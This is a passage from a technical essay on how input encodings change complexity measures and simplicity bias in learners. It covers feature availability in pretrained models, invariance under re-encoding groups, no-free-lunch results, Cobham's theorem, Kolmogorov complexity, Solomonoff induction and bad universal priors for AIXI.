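These code lengths include the probe but not ELMo, which its developers trained on billions of words. They measure only the second part of the two-part count, the description length of the function given the features. They are still informative because ELMo's training didn't use the part-of-speech labels.

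### Pretraining and feature use

Whether a network relies on a feature depends on how well the feature predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it. Paren calls these *predictivity* and *availability*. A pretrained model makes some features much more available than they were in the raw text.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether availability predicts what a model does after *fine-tuning* (further training on a particular task). They built 20 datasets for judging whether sentences are grammatical. In each, a target feature always indicated the right answer, and a spurious feature usually occurred with it. For example, the target feature might be that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature that the noun just before the verb is singular.

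They then added ungrammatical sentences with only the spurious feature, and recorded the smallest share that made the model almost perfect. If s is the spurious feature and t the target, their measure of relative ease is

description length of s / description length of t.

Models needed fewer counterexamples when this ratio was higher. Among the pretrained language models, the rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, but only −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models often learned it without any counterexamples.

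Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown that availability causes this. Unlike most probes, theirs also let the pretrained weights change while measuring description length. The result is therefore closer to showing that a model given competing features relies on those it learns quickly on their own, and is not strictly a test of frozen features. It is still useful because one can measure the two features separately before fine-tuning on the real task.

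When a network computes two features perfectly, the easier one can still explain much more of the variance in its internal vectors. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network with 32 input bits to report one bit and, separately, the parity of four others. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the single bit explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the parity around 5%. When only the two directions of greatest variance were kept, accuracy stayed perfect on the single bit but fell to chance on the parity.

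The network represents the single bit more strongly than the parity partly because it learns the bit first. Training it on the parity first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The other reason is that a network can build a parity from intermediate features in several ways, which spreads the parity's variance over more directions. This bias toward simpler features is common, but in one image experiment, networks with shortcut connections represented shape more strongly than color, even though they learned color first.

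"Easy" again means easy to compute from the input bits. If all input strings are equally likely, an XOR re-encoding that swaps the two tasks also swaps their shares of the variance.

These differences in variance affect later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's features, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers favored the easy one. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) traces such a preference in one kind of linear classifier to directions with large variance. Whitening the features, which makes the variance equal in all directions, substantially reduced reliance on spurious features.

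V-information for logistic regression can't detect this change. If whitening is invertible, logistic regression can represent exactly the same predictors by adjusting its weights, so the usable information stays the same. Whitening changes only which of those predictors training selects.

The brightness of a single pixel can affect how much a network relies on it. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a spurious pixel to images of handwritten digits and compared gradient descent on small batches with Muon, an optimizer that learns features at more equal rates. When the pixel was dim, gradient descent relied on it less than Muon did, because the digit dominated learning, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. Researchers who measure how available a feature is should therefore report the input scale and the optimizer as well as the network.

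## Choosing a measure that a class of re-encodings leaves unchanged

One way to keep complexity scores from changing with the encoding is to use only measures that re-encoding leaves unchanged. The number of +1/−1 terms was the same in binary and Gray code, but it was also 1 for all three tasks. Any such measure loses some ability to distinguish functions, and we can calculate how much.

A measure is *invariant* under a re-encoding r if it gives every function f the same score as the re-encoded function f′(z) = f(r⁻¹(z)). Suppose the allowed re-encodings form a *group*, which means that undoing one of them, or performing two in a row, is also allowed. The functions then fall into separate classes, with two functions in the same class if an allowed re-encoding turns one into the other. An invariant measure gives all members of a class the same score, so it can give at most as many different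 scores as there are classes.

### Allowing every re-encoding

If we allow every one-to-one map of a finite input set onto itself, a function's class depends only on how many inputs get each output.

To prove this, suppose f and g give each answer to equally many inputs. For every answer y, pair off the inputs to which f gives y with those to which g gives y. Together these pairs form a one-to-one map r with

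g(r(x)) = f(x)

for every x, so r turns f into g. In the other direction, a re-encoding only moves answers from one input to another, so it can't change how many there are of each. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, state this result as a lemma.

With two bits, for example, XOR outputs 1 on 01 and 10, while the function that copies the first bit outputs 1 on 10 and 11. Swapping the codes 01 and 11 turns one function into the other.

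For yes/no tasks, a measure that every re-encoding leaves unchanged can therefore depend only on the number of yes answers. Entropy is one such measure. Grouped by number of yes answers, the 2¹²⁸ functions of seven bits fall into 129 classes, the largest of which contains about 2.4 × 10³⁷ functions. That class includes a single input bit, the parity of all seven bits and a vast number of patternless labelings, so they all get the same score.

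### The no-free-lunch theorem

A set of functions is *closed under permutation* if it contains every re-encoded version of each of its members, so it consists of whole classes. For example, the four functions on two-bit strings that output 1 on exactly one string form a closed set. Adding the function that outputs 1 when the first bit is 0 makes the set no longer closed, because swapping 01 and 10 turns that function into one that outputs 1 when the second bit is 0, which is not in the set.

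Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that, if every function in a set is equally likely, all search algorithms have the same average performance on the set if and only if it is closed under permutation. The theorem covers algorithms that look up a function's value at one input after another, never repeat an input, and are scored only on the values they have seen.

Suppose a function outputs 1 for exactly one of the numbers 0 to 15, and all sixteen such functions are equally likely. The 1 could be anywhere, so no search order is better than another. In general, if n of N inputs have the desired value, every algorithm needs an average of

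(N + 1)/(n + 1)

lookups to find one, which is 8.5 here.

The theorem is about search, but the same reasoning applies to learning from examples. If all arrangements of the answers are equally likely, a learner can tell from the training labels how common each answer is, but not which of the remaining inputs have it. A fully invariant measure can't explain generalization, because the functions that score below any given limit form a closed set, and looking for patterns doesn't help a learner on such a set.

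Igel and Toussaint prove that the result holds if and only if functions in the same class are equally likely, so probabilities can differ between classes. The prior of an untrained network with one-hot inputs meets this condition.

Closed sets are extremely rare. For functions of three bits, only 2⁹ − 1 = 511 of about 10⁷⁷ sets are nonempty and closed. Igel and Toussaint (2001), in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, also argue that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form a closed set, because such problems usually come with some notion of which inputs are neighbors, and permutations don't preserve it.

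Even a very weak limit on complexity can break closure. An input is a local minimum if every string that differs from it in one bit has a higher output. Parity has 2ⁿ⁻¹ local minima, the most possible, and only its negation has as many. Excluding these two functions leaves a set that is not closed. Streeter showed in 2003 that the no-free-lunch result also fails for functions with sufficiently short descriptions. A useful simplicity bias therefore needs a measure that some re-encodings change.

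### What survives for three bits

Several natural groups of re-encodings lie between allowing none and allowing all. Three-bit functions are a good test case because there are only 256 of them.

By *Burnside's lemma*, the number of classes for any group of allowed re-encodings is the average number of functions that a re-encoding in the group leaves unchanged (Hou, 2020, *On the Number of Affine Equivalence Classes of Boolean Functions*). Applying a re-encoding repeatedly moves the input strings around in cycles. The re-encoding leaves a function unchanged exactly when the function is constant on every cycle, so a re-encoding with c cycles leaves 2ᶜ functions unchanged.

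There are six ways to reorder three bits:

- Keeping the order puts each of the eight strings in a cycle of its own, so it leaves all 256 functions unchanged.
- Each of the three swaps of two bits leaves four strings in place and exchanges the other four in pairs. That makes six cycles and 64 unchanged functions.
- Each of the two cyclic shifts leaves 000 and 111 in place and moves the rest in two cycles of three. That makes four cycles and 16 unchanged functions.

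The number of classes is therefore (256 + 3 × 64 + 2 × 16)/6 = 80.

A larger group also allows negating bits. An even larger group consists of the *invertible affine maps* over the two-element field, where addition is XOR and multiplication is AND. In such a map, each new bit is the XOR of some of the old bits, possibly negated, and the old bits can be recovered from the new ones. Converting binary to Gray code is one example.

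| Allowed changes | Re-encodings | Classes | Some invariant measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 256 | All |
| Reorder bits | 6 | 80 | Number of 0/1 terms |
| Reorder and negate bits | 48 | 22 | Average sensitivity, relevant inputs, linear separability |
| Invertible affine maps | 1,344 | 10 | Algebraic degree, multiplicative complexity, number of +1/−1 terms |
| All re-encodings | 40,320 | 9 | Entropy |

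The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists the same counts of 80 (*A003180*), 22 (*A000616*) and 10 (*A000214*). The last count is 9 because there can be anywhere from zero to eight ones.

Reordering or negating the input bits doesn't change a function's average sensitivity. The eight strings are the corners of a cube, and flipping one bit means moving along an edge. Average sensitivity depends only on how many edges connect corners with different outputs. Reordering and negating bits rotate or reflect the cube, so they don't change this number. An invariant measure can distinguish at most the 22 classes, and average sensitivity distinguishes fewer because a cube has twelve edges, which allows at most 13 values.

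Some sources count fewer classes because they treat more functions as equivalent. OEIS's *Number of NPN-equivalence classes of Boolean functions of n or fewer variables* lists 14 classes instead of 22 because negating the output also counts as no change. Hou points out that some authors also allow XORing one function with an affine function when defining affine equivalence, which reduces the 10 classes to three and makes parity equivalent to a constant.

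On three bits, affine maps leave only one more class than the full set of re-encodings. This is misleading, because the gap grows quickly:

| Bits | Reorder | Reorder and negate | Affine | All re-encodings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 | 22 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 3,984 | 402 | 32 | 17 |
| 5 | 37 million | 1.2 million | 382 | 33 |
| 6 | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 4.0 × 10¹⁴ | 15.8 million | 65 |

With seven bits there are about 1.6 × 10²² affine classes, so an affine-invariant measure can still make very fine distinctions, while a fully invariant one can give at most 129 different scores.

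### Measures for which XOR is free

Every yes/no function of bits can be written in exactly one way as an XOR of ANDs of input bits, possibly with the constant 1. The *algebraic degree* is the number of bits in the largest AND. Majority on three bits is

b₁b₂ ⊕ b₁b₃ ⊕ b₂b₃,

so its algebraic degree is 2, although the degree of its Fourier expansion is 3. Parity is b₁ ⊕ b₂ ⊕ b₃, with algebraic degree 1.

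An invertible affine map replaces each bit with an XOR of bits, possibly XORed with 1. Expanding a product of k such expressions gives terms of at most k bits each, so the map can't raise a function's algebraic degree. It can't lower the degree either, because then its inverse, which is also affine, would raise it.

The *multiplicative complexity* of a function is the smallest number of two-input AND gates in a circuit for it, when XOR and NOT gates cost nothing. An affine map needs only XOR and NOT gates. Placing these in front of a circuit re-encodes its inputs without adding an AND gate, so this measure is invariant too. Majority needs one AND gate, because it equals

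b₁ ⊕ (b₁ ⊕ b₂)(b₁ ⊕ b₃).

The ten affine classes of three-bit functions are:

| Number of ones | Functions per class | Example, for the smaller number | Algebraic degree | AND gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 1 | Constant 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 8 | AND of all three bits | 3 | 2 |
| 2 or 6 | 28 | AND of two bits | 2 | 1 |
| 3 or 5 | 56 | b₁ and (b₂ or b₃) | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 14 | A single bit, or parity | 1 | 0 |
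| 4 | 56 | Majority | 2 | 1 |

Affine maps therefore merge the same functions as the full set of re-encodings, except that they split the functions with four ones into two groups. The smaller group contains the single bits, the XORs of two or three bits, and the negations of all these.

Replacing the last of the three bits with the XOR of all three turns parity into a single bit. Every affine-invariant measure must therefore give parity and a single bit the same complexity score, even though parity has sensitivity 3, the highest possible, and a single bit has sensitivity 1. Affine invariance also explains why the number of +1/−1 terms didn't distinguish the tasks in binary and Gray code. An affine map turns every parity in the Fourier expansion into another parity, possibly with the opposite sign, so the number of terms stays the same.

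Whether a measure should ignore XOR gates depends on its purpose. In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute a function together without revealing their inputs to one another. In one common method, the resources needed depend mainly on the number of AND gates, so multiplicative complexity is a natural measure. The affine group also fits the worst-case hardness of learning parities from statistical queries, because XOR re-encodings leave that hardness unchanged.

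The affine group is too large for ordinary networks that read bits. The five-bit function whose outputs are 1001 repeated eight times never appeared in Mingard and colleagues' random draws, yet it has algebraic degree 1, the same as a single input bit.

Multiplicative complexity is also hard to calculate. According to *Think Locally Before Computing Jointly* (2026), exact methods work only for functions with at most six inputs, apart from special classes such as symmetric functions. For larger functions, researchers look for a circuit with few AND gates, which gives only an upper bound on the complexity.

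Any measure becomes invariant if we take its lowest score over all re-encodings in the group. For example, the lowest average sensitivity over affine maps is 1 for both parity and a single bit. But there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ affine maps on seven bits, and an incomplete search can give different scores to two functions that are re-encodings of each other.

### Cobham's theorem on number bases

These groups rearrange strings of a fixed length, but changing the base of a number changes both its length and its digits. *Finite automata* provide one notion of simplicity that applies in every base. A finite automaton reads a number one digit at a time, and its only memory is its current state, which is one of finitely many. It *recognizes* a set of numbers if its final state always shows whether the number is in the set.

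An automaton can recognize the multiples of any number m in any base b. It tracks the remainder s when the number read so far is divided by m. When it reads a digit d, it replaces s with the remainder of bs + d. For even numbers in base 3, this means tracking whether the sum of the digits so far is even.

Powers of two behave differently:

| Power of two | Base 2 | Base 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
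| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 100 | 11 |
| 8 | 1000 | 22 |
| 16 | 10000 | 121 |
| 32 | 100000 | 1012 |
| 64 | 1000000 | 2101 |

A finite automaton can recognize the powers of two in base 2 with three states, because it only has to check for a single 1 followed by zeros. No finite automaton can recognize them in base 3.

Suppose one could. While reading a power of two with more digits than the automaton has states, it must enter some state twice. The block of digits between these two visits brings it back to the same state, so it must also accept the number if this block appears i times in a row, for any i. If the block has k digits, the resulting numbers have the form

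Nᵢ = A·3^(ki) + B,

where A and B don't depend on i and A is positive. As i grows, the ratio Nᵢ₊₁/Nᵢ approaches 3ᵏ. But every Nᵢ is a power of two, so every ratio is also a power of two. Ratios of this kind can approach 3ᵏ only if 3ᵏ is itself a power of two, which is impossible because it is odd and greater than 1.

Cobham (1969), in *On the base-dependence of sets of numbers recognizable by finite automata*, proved that the powers of two are typical and that the even numbers are an exception. Two bases k and l are *multiplicatively independent* if no positive power of k equals a positive power of l. Bases 2 and 8 are not independent, because 2³ = 8, but 2 and 3 are, and so are 6 and 10, although they share a factor. Cobham showed that finite automata can recognize a set in two multiplicatively independent bases if and only if the set is *eventually periodic*, meaning that for some period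 p, every sufficiently large n is in the set exactly when n + p is.

Rigo (2012), in *Numeration Systems*, divides sets of whole numbers into three categories on this basis:

| Recognizable in | Examples |
|---|---|
| Every base | Even numbers, and all other eventually periodic sets |
| Only bases that share a power with one particular base | Powers of two, and numbers with an odd number of binary ones |
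| No base | Squares, primes |

Automata distinguish "odd" from "odd number of ones", the two tasks whose ranking changed between binary and Gray code. Each task needs only two states in base 2. In base 3, an automaton can still recognize the odd numbers, but not the numbers with an odd number of binary ones. Switching from binary to Gray code doesn't change which sets an automaton can recognize, because an automaton that reads from the left can recover each binary digit by remembering one bit.

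This gives a test of base-independence that needs an automaton for only one base. *An efficient algorithm to decide periodicity of b-recognisable sets using MSDF convention* (2017) cites a procedure by Marsault and Sakarovitch that decides whether the set of numbers an automaton accepts is eventually periodic. For an automaton with n states that reads base b numbers starting from the last digit, the procedure takes time of order b·n·log n.

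Cobham's theorem can't be used to compare tasks on a limited range of numbers, because every finite set is eventually periodic. A set that is recognizable in every base can also be harder to recognize in some bases than in others. For example, an automaton that reads digits from the left needs 11 states to recognize multiples of 1,024 in base 2, but 1,024 states in base 3. The Collatz networks learned the same periodic classes of numbers in the same order in every base, but got much further through that order in some bases than in others.

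The theorem also depends on which objects are encoded. *A Cobham theorem for expansive bases in orders of number fields* (Chiera and Safer, 2026) extends it to systems such as the numbers a + b√2, where a and b are whole numbers. Bases 2 and 3 are still multiplicatively independent there, but automata in both bases can recognize the ordinary whole numbers, which form a single line in a two-dimensional grid and so aren't periodic in both directions. Chiera and Safer therefore replace multiplicative independence with two stricter conditions and prove that both are necessary.

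### Choosing the group

The choice of group should depend on the learner or the task. To explain a particular network's bias toward some functions, the group should contain the re-encodings that don't change the network's prior over functions. For a suitable fully connected network with +1/−1 inputs, these include reordering and negating input bits. Functions that differ only by these re-encodings have the same prior probability, so the 256 functions of three bits have at most 22 different prior probabilities.

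If a re-encoding changes a measure but not the network's prior, the measure gives different scores to functions that the network is equally likely to compute. For example, on five bits, the Lempel–Ziv score is 15 for the function that copies the last bit and 20 for the one that copies the second-to-last, but a network whose prior doesn't depend on the order of its input bits is equally likely to compute either. A measure that is unchanged by more re-encodings than the prior can give the same score to functions with different prior probabilities, as algebraic degree does for networks that read bits.

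If the aim is to describe the task itself, the group should contain the re-encodings that don't change the task's meaning. If product codes are arbitrary names, every reassignment of codes is allowed, and a complexity measure can depend only on how many products have each answer. This is the correct result, because arbitrary names contain no pattern. Whole numbers do have an order, and Igel and Toussaint note that bit strings can count as neighbors when the numbers they represent are neighbors. Counting the label changes between neighboring numbers therefore gives the same result however the numbers are written.

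Rowe and Vose take a similar approach to search in *Unbiased Black Box Search Algorithms*. They define an algorithm's bias relative to the symmetries of the class of problems it has to solve.

It is best to choose the group before calculating any scores, because someone who chooses it afterwards can make any balanced yes/no task as simple as a single bit by including one convenient re-encoding. The report should name the group along with the measure, as in "algebraic degree 1, invariant under affine maps of the four binary digits". One can check the claimed invariance by applying random members of the group to the truth table and recalculating the score, which should not change.

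## Charging for the encoding in bits

A re-encoding can turn any balanced yes/no task into one that reads a single bit, but describing the re-encoding also takes bits. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of their 2025 article, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) defend listing truth tables in ascending order on these grounds, arguing that a much more complex order would take more bits to specify. If we always count the bits needed to describe the encoding, an unusual encoding might never reduce the total description length.

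### The invariance theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes a chosen computer U print x:

C_U(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x},

where p is a string of bits and |p| is its length. A truth table is a string, so the definition also covers functions. No algorithm can find this minimum for every string, since some programs run forever and there is no general way to recognize them. But any program that prints x gives an upper bound, and counting gives lower bounds for most strings. There are fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k bits, so fewer than 2ᵏ strings can have a complexity below k.

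The definition depends on U. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, trace the standard way of limiting this dependence to Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov in the 1960s. A computer U is *universal* if, for every other computer V, there is a fixed string v such that

U(vp) = V(p) for every program p.

The string v acts as an interpreter that lets U run programs written for V. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then vp is a program for x on U, so

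C_U(x) ≤ C_V(x) + |v|.

If V is universal too, the same argument works in the other direction. The complexities of x on two universal computers therefore differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. This is the *invariance theorem*.

### What a re-encoding costs

Suppose f is a truth table and f′ is the table of the same task after a re-encoding r. To print f′, a program can first generate f, then generate r, and finally move each entry of f to its new place. Joining two programs end to end raises a small problem, because U has to know where the first one stops. The usual solution is to allow only programs that mark their own end, and K stands for the complexity measured with such programs. Then

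K(f′) ≤ K(f) + K(r) + c,

where c pays for the instructions that combine the parts. A program that knows r can also undo it, so f and f′ can trade places:

K(f) ≤ K(f′) + K(r) + c.

Rearranging the second line gives K(r) ≥ K(f) − K(f′) − c. Apart from the constant, describing a re-encoding takes at least as many bits as it saves in describing the function. For example, adding the correct answer to the front of every code makes the new function very simple, but the rule for making the codes then contains the whole task, so the trick doesn't reduce the total number of bits by more than that constant.

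### Truth tables with 128 entries

There are 128! ways to order the entries of a seven-bit truth table. Picking out one of them takes

log₂(128!) ≈ 716 bits,

and by the counting argument most orders have no description much shorter than that. The table itself has only 128 bits. Mingard and colleagues are therefore right that someone who scrambles the inputs can't report the new score and leave out the order.

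Specifying an order that simplifies a particular table can take far fewer than 716 bits, because many orders simplify it equally well. If a table has 64 ones, 64! × 64! of the orders turn it into 10 repeated 64 times. Specifying one of these, no matter which, takes about 716 − 592 = 124 bits. Picking out one table among all those with 64 ones takes the same number of bits, so for a patternless table, reordering saves almost exactly as many bits as it takes to specify the order.

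The charge is far smaller for re-encodings that follow a rule. Once a program describes a whole family of re-encodings, it needs only enough extra bits to select one member:

| Family of re-encodings of seven bits | Members | Bits to select one |
|---|---|---|
| Binary to Gray code | 1 | 0 |
| Replace one bit with its XOR with another | 42 | 5.4 |
| Reorder the bits | 5,040 | 12.3 |
| Reorder and negate the bits | 645,120 | 19.3 |
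| Invertible affine maps | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | 54.2 |
| All re-encodings | 3.9 × 10²¹⁵ | 716.2 |

Counting the bits needed to describe the encoding therefore rules out scrambled orders but barely penalizes the XOR that swapped evenness with a task the five-bit networks never computed. Gray code takes even fewer bits to describe. The instruction is "XOR the number with itself shifted one place to the right", which works for any number of bits. Yet it turns the last binary digit, which has sensitivity 1, into the parity of all n Gray bits, which has sensitivity n. On five bits, it also raises the Lempel–Ziv score of "odd" from 15 to 45.

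This change makes little difference to Kolmogorov complexity. A short program can compute the parity of any number of bits, so for a given n, the complexities of parity and a single bit differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on n. The invariance argument shows that re-encoding by a short rule is harmless for Kolmogorov complexity, but it doesn't extend to sensitivity, Lempel–Ziv scores or networks, which the re-encoding can affect strongly.

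The table is still useful as a correction for searching. If a researcher tries every way to reorder and negate the seven bits and reports the lowest complexity score, up to 19.3 bits should be added to that score to account for the search. Bauwens and colleagues describe the same idea in statistics. When one of k possible events, each with small probability p, occurs and nobody chose it in advance, the evidence is weaker by a factor of k. An event of complexity C belongs to a family of about 2^C events that are at least as simple, so they multiply its probability by 2^C. A thousand tails in a row are evidence against a fair coin because the sequence is very improbable and very simple, while a typical sequence is just as improbable but not simple.

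### When the constant is larger than the string

All these results hold only up to a constant, and for short strings the constant can be larger than all the other terms. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a computer without some arbitrariness, but he expected reasonable choices to give complexities that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That is precise enough for his example, the text of *War and Peace*. Leonid Levin, who proposed a specific computer in the 1970s to reduce the arbitrariness, pointed out that complexity often appears in an exponent, where only a constant of some tens of bits is acceptable. The bound on a network's prior, 2^(−aK + b), has K in the exponent, so if a is 1, an error of ten bits in K changes the bound by a factor of about a thousand.

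Bauwens and colleagues collect some actual sizes. The most compact system they discuss is John Tromp's, which is based on combinatory logic, a very small programming language.

| Constant | Size in bits | Compared with a 128-bit table | Compared with a million-bit string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tromp's universal program, which can run all others | 425 | 3.3 times | 0.04% |
| Tromp's proved cost of combining the descriptions of two strings | 1,876 | 15 times | 0.2% |
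| An interpreter for an ordinary programming language (rough estimate) | 10,000 to 100,000 | 80 to 800 times | 1% to 10% |

The second row concerns the same kind of step as the constant c in the re-encoding formula. Adding 5.4 bits for an encoding means little if the proved bound for joining two descriptions is 1,876 bits. Better programming might lower Tromp's upper bound, but it would have to fall enormously before the formula could compare two seven-bit functions.

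The invariance theorem doesn't restrict the ranking of 128-entry tables. For any numbering of all 2¹²⁸ tables, we can build a computer V that accepts two kinds of program. The first kind is a 0 followed by a table's number, and V prints that table. The second kind is 200 ones followed by a program for U, which V runs. V is universal because it can run any program for U. Every table has a program of the first kind with at most 129 bits, and programs of the second kind have at least 200, so V's complexities follow the chosen numbering, even if it puts the most chaotic tables first.

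An extra 200 bits would hardly matter for a string of a million bits. But the theorem sets no limit on the constant in the other direction. To simulate V, U needs a copy of the numbering, which is extremely long for most numberings. The obvious objection is that V is an unreasonable computer, and the defense of Kolmogorov complexity for short strings depends on making that objection precise.

### Müller's search for a natural computer

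Müller's *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible* starts with a milder example. Let s be the string of results from a million coin flips. An ordinary computer almost certainly needs about a million bits of input to print s. A second computer prints s when given the single bit 0, and if its input starts with 1, it runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. Switching to the second computer reduces the complexity of s from about a million bits to one.

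The second computer can emulate the first using one extra bit, but the first needs all of s to emulate the second. Müller proposed weighting each computer by how easily other computers emulate it. The probability of a string would then be the weighted average, over all computers, of the probability that the computer prints the string when fed random bits. The string's complexity would be the negative logarithm of this average. Contrived computers would have very little weight, and nobody would have to choose a single reference computer.

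The weights were to come from a random walk among universal computers. Fixing the first input bit of a universal computer gives another computer, which receives only the remaining bits. At least one of the two possible first bits gives a universal computer, and the walk moves to that computer, choosing at random if both do. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each computer would be that computer's weight.

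Müller proved that the walk doesn't settle. The proof constructs an endless chain of universal computers M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. From Mᵢ, the next i random bits lead to Mᵢ₊₁ unless they are all zeros, in which case the walk returns to an ordinary computer. The probability of staying on the chain forever is

½ × ¾ × ⅞ × … ≈ 0.29,

so the walk can leave the ordinary computers and never come back. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus, since each member mostly emulates a slightly modified copy of itself.

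A second proof explains the failure better. It applies a computable one-to-one renaming of all strings to the output of every computer. If one computer leads to another on a given bit, their renamed versions do the same, so the pattern of emulation is unchanged. A string and its renamed version must then have equal probability. But renamings can map any string to infinitely many others, and infinitely many equal positive probabilities can't add up to 1. Restricting the walk to a smaller set of computers doesn't give a unique answer either, because renaming the outputs of that set produces another set that works equally well.

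Renaming is re-encoding. Müller gives the example of a box of gas, whose state one can write down with the positions first or the velocities first. The link to the choice of computer is exact, since

C_U(σ(x)) = C_V(x),

where V is the computer that runs U and then undoes σ. Re-encoding the string and changing the computer are two descriptions of the same change. The charge K(r) therefore can't settle which of two encodings is the unusual one. It has the same value up to a constant in both directions, so someone who starts from Gray code can demand that users of binary pay it.

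Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the computer must fail for this reason. The proofs cover only the random walk, but the argument is convincing for any method that treats all renamings alike. The argument doesn't apply to methods that use outside information, such as facts about physics or about a particular learner.

### Small computers and short interpreters

A natural reply is to allow only small computers. Levin and Tromp each proposed one, and Gregory Chaitin used a version of the programming language LISP to define complexity. Any of these proposals would exclude a computer with a million coin flips built in, and they give definite numbers that anyone can check. However, Bauwens and colleagues observe that nobody seems to have made any further practical or theoretical use of Levin's or Chaitin's computer.

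Whether an interpreter counts as small also depends on the language used to measure its size. One could require the interpreter to be short on some reference computer, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this only moves the choice to the reference computer. Another method is to run all Turing machines (simple idealized computers) with a given number of states and count how often they output each string. This avoids choosing a single machine, but the result still depends on the design the machines share.

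Tightening the definition doesn't help either. Kolmogorov required only that a computer's complexities be minimal up to a constant, while Solomonoff required it to run every other computer's programs after a fixed prefix. Solomonoff's condition is stricter, but Bauwens and colleagues prove that it doesn't rule out any complexity functions, because for every computer that meets Kolmogorov's condition, another meets Solomonoff's and gives every string the same complexity.

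They also show how easily one can adapt a computer to a purpose. Take any computable transformation A and define a new computer U′ by

U′(1p) = U(p) and U′(0p) = A(U′(p)).

No string's complexity rises by more than one bit, but applying A now takes at most one bit. Bauwens and colleagues propose this for getting small constants in mathematical proofs, and it works well for that. But A could also be a scrambled order of the 128 table entries. The 716 bits that specify this order would then be part of the computer, and using it would add only one bit. The number of bits charged for an encoding is meaningful only if the researcher fixes the computer first, without looking at the encodings to be compared.

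### Agreement in the long run

The main defense of universal computers is that the choice stops mattering once there are enough data. It comes from *Solomonoff induction*, a method of predicting the next bit of a sequence. The method gives a string s the probability that U prints it when fed random bits,

P_U(s) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

with the sum running over all programs p that print s. Short programs contribute most, so simple strings are more probable. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents this prior as the solution to the old problem of how to choose prior probabilities. On a sequence that some program generates without randomness, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the computer changes this limit only by a constant.

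The trouble with short strings returns here in another form. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives the guarantee for a predictor that averages over many others, with a starting weight wᵢ for predictor i. If a prediction costs −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that actually came next, then on any sequence the averaging predictor's total cost exceeds that of predictor i by at most

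−log₂ wᵢ.

If the weight is 2^(−K), the excess loss is at most K bits. Suppose the sequence is the 128 labels of a truth table. Guessing every label with probability ½ gives a total loss of 128 bits. If the best predictor takes 425 bits to describe on the chosen computer, the guarantee allows a total loss of at least 425 bits, which is more than the loss from guessing.

The guarantee also doesn't depend on a preference for simplicity. It holds for any positive weights, including weights that put the first million predictors in reverse order of complexity. Mingard and colleagues summarize a related criticism by Sterkenburg, that a suitable choice of computer can make any string arbitrarily simple. This becomes irrelevant with unlimited data, but then the only remaining assumption is that the data come from a computable source, which is not Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler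 explanations.

A further problem is that no computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly. Sterkenburg presents a proof that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Take any computable predictor and build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most ½. The sequence is computable, because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. For example, suppose a predictor estimates the probability of a 1 as

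(number of ones so far + 1)/(number of bits so far + 2).

If the construction chooses 0 whenever there is a tie, it produces the sequence 010101…. The predictor's estimates converge to ½, while a predictor that always predicts the opposite of the last bit is right on every bit after the first.

Neth argued in 2022 that two defences of universal priors don't work together, a dilemma Mingard and colleagues also discuss. Defenders answer the objection about the choice of computer by saying that universal priors eventually agree, and the objection about computability by pointing to approximations, such as stopping the search for programs after a fixed time. But every computable approximation has sequences it can never learn, and two approximations can have different ones, as the two simple predictors above do. They can then disagree forever, however much data they share. Only the uncomputable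 priors are guaranteed to agree, and nobody can use those. Requiring all approximations to rule out the same sequences would add an assumption about the world that the universal prior was meant to avoid.

Networks and Lempel–Ziv scores are computable, so the second side of the dilemma applies to them. It also applies to the speed prior, Jürgen Schmidhuber's computable alternative, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This answers the objection that some short programs take absurdly long to run, but both the length and the time still depend on the computer.

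### When the learner chooses its own data

Even with an uncomputable universal prior, a learner may never recover from a bad choice of computer if its actions determine what it sees. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward.

Their first example uses XOR. Suppose the agent's actions are bits and only its first m steps count. A modified computer reads m random bits before each program and XORs them with the agent's actions. Since every string of m bits is equally likely, every sequence of actions has the same expected result, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. Leike and Hutter call this computer unnatural because all its programs are longer than m bits, and the construction fails if the agent lives longer than m steps. As with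 short strings, a constant of m bits is large enough to make the measure uninformative over m steps.

In the second example, the prior has a lasting effect. The example takes any computable policy, however foolish, and mixes an ordinary universal prior with an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after it deviates. While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so it never finds evidence against the zero-reward environment. With rewards between 0 and 1 and suitable weights, deviating has an expected reward below 0.1, so the agent keeps following the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so.

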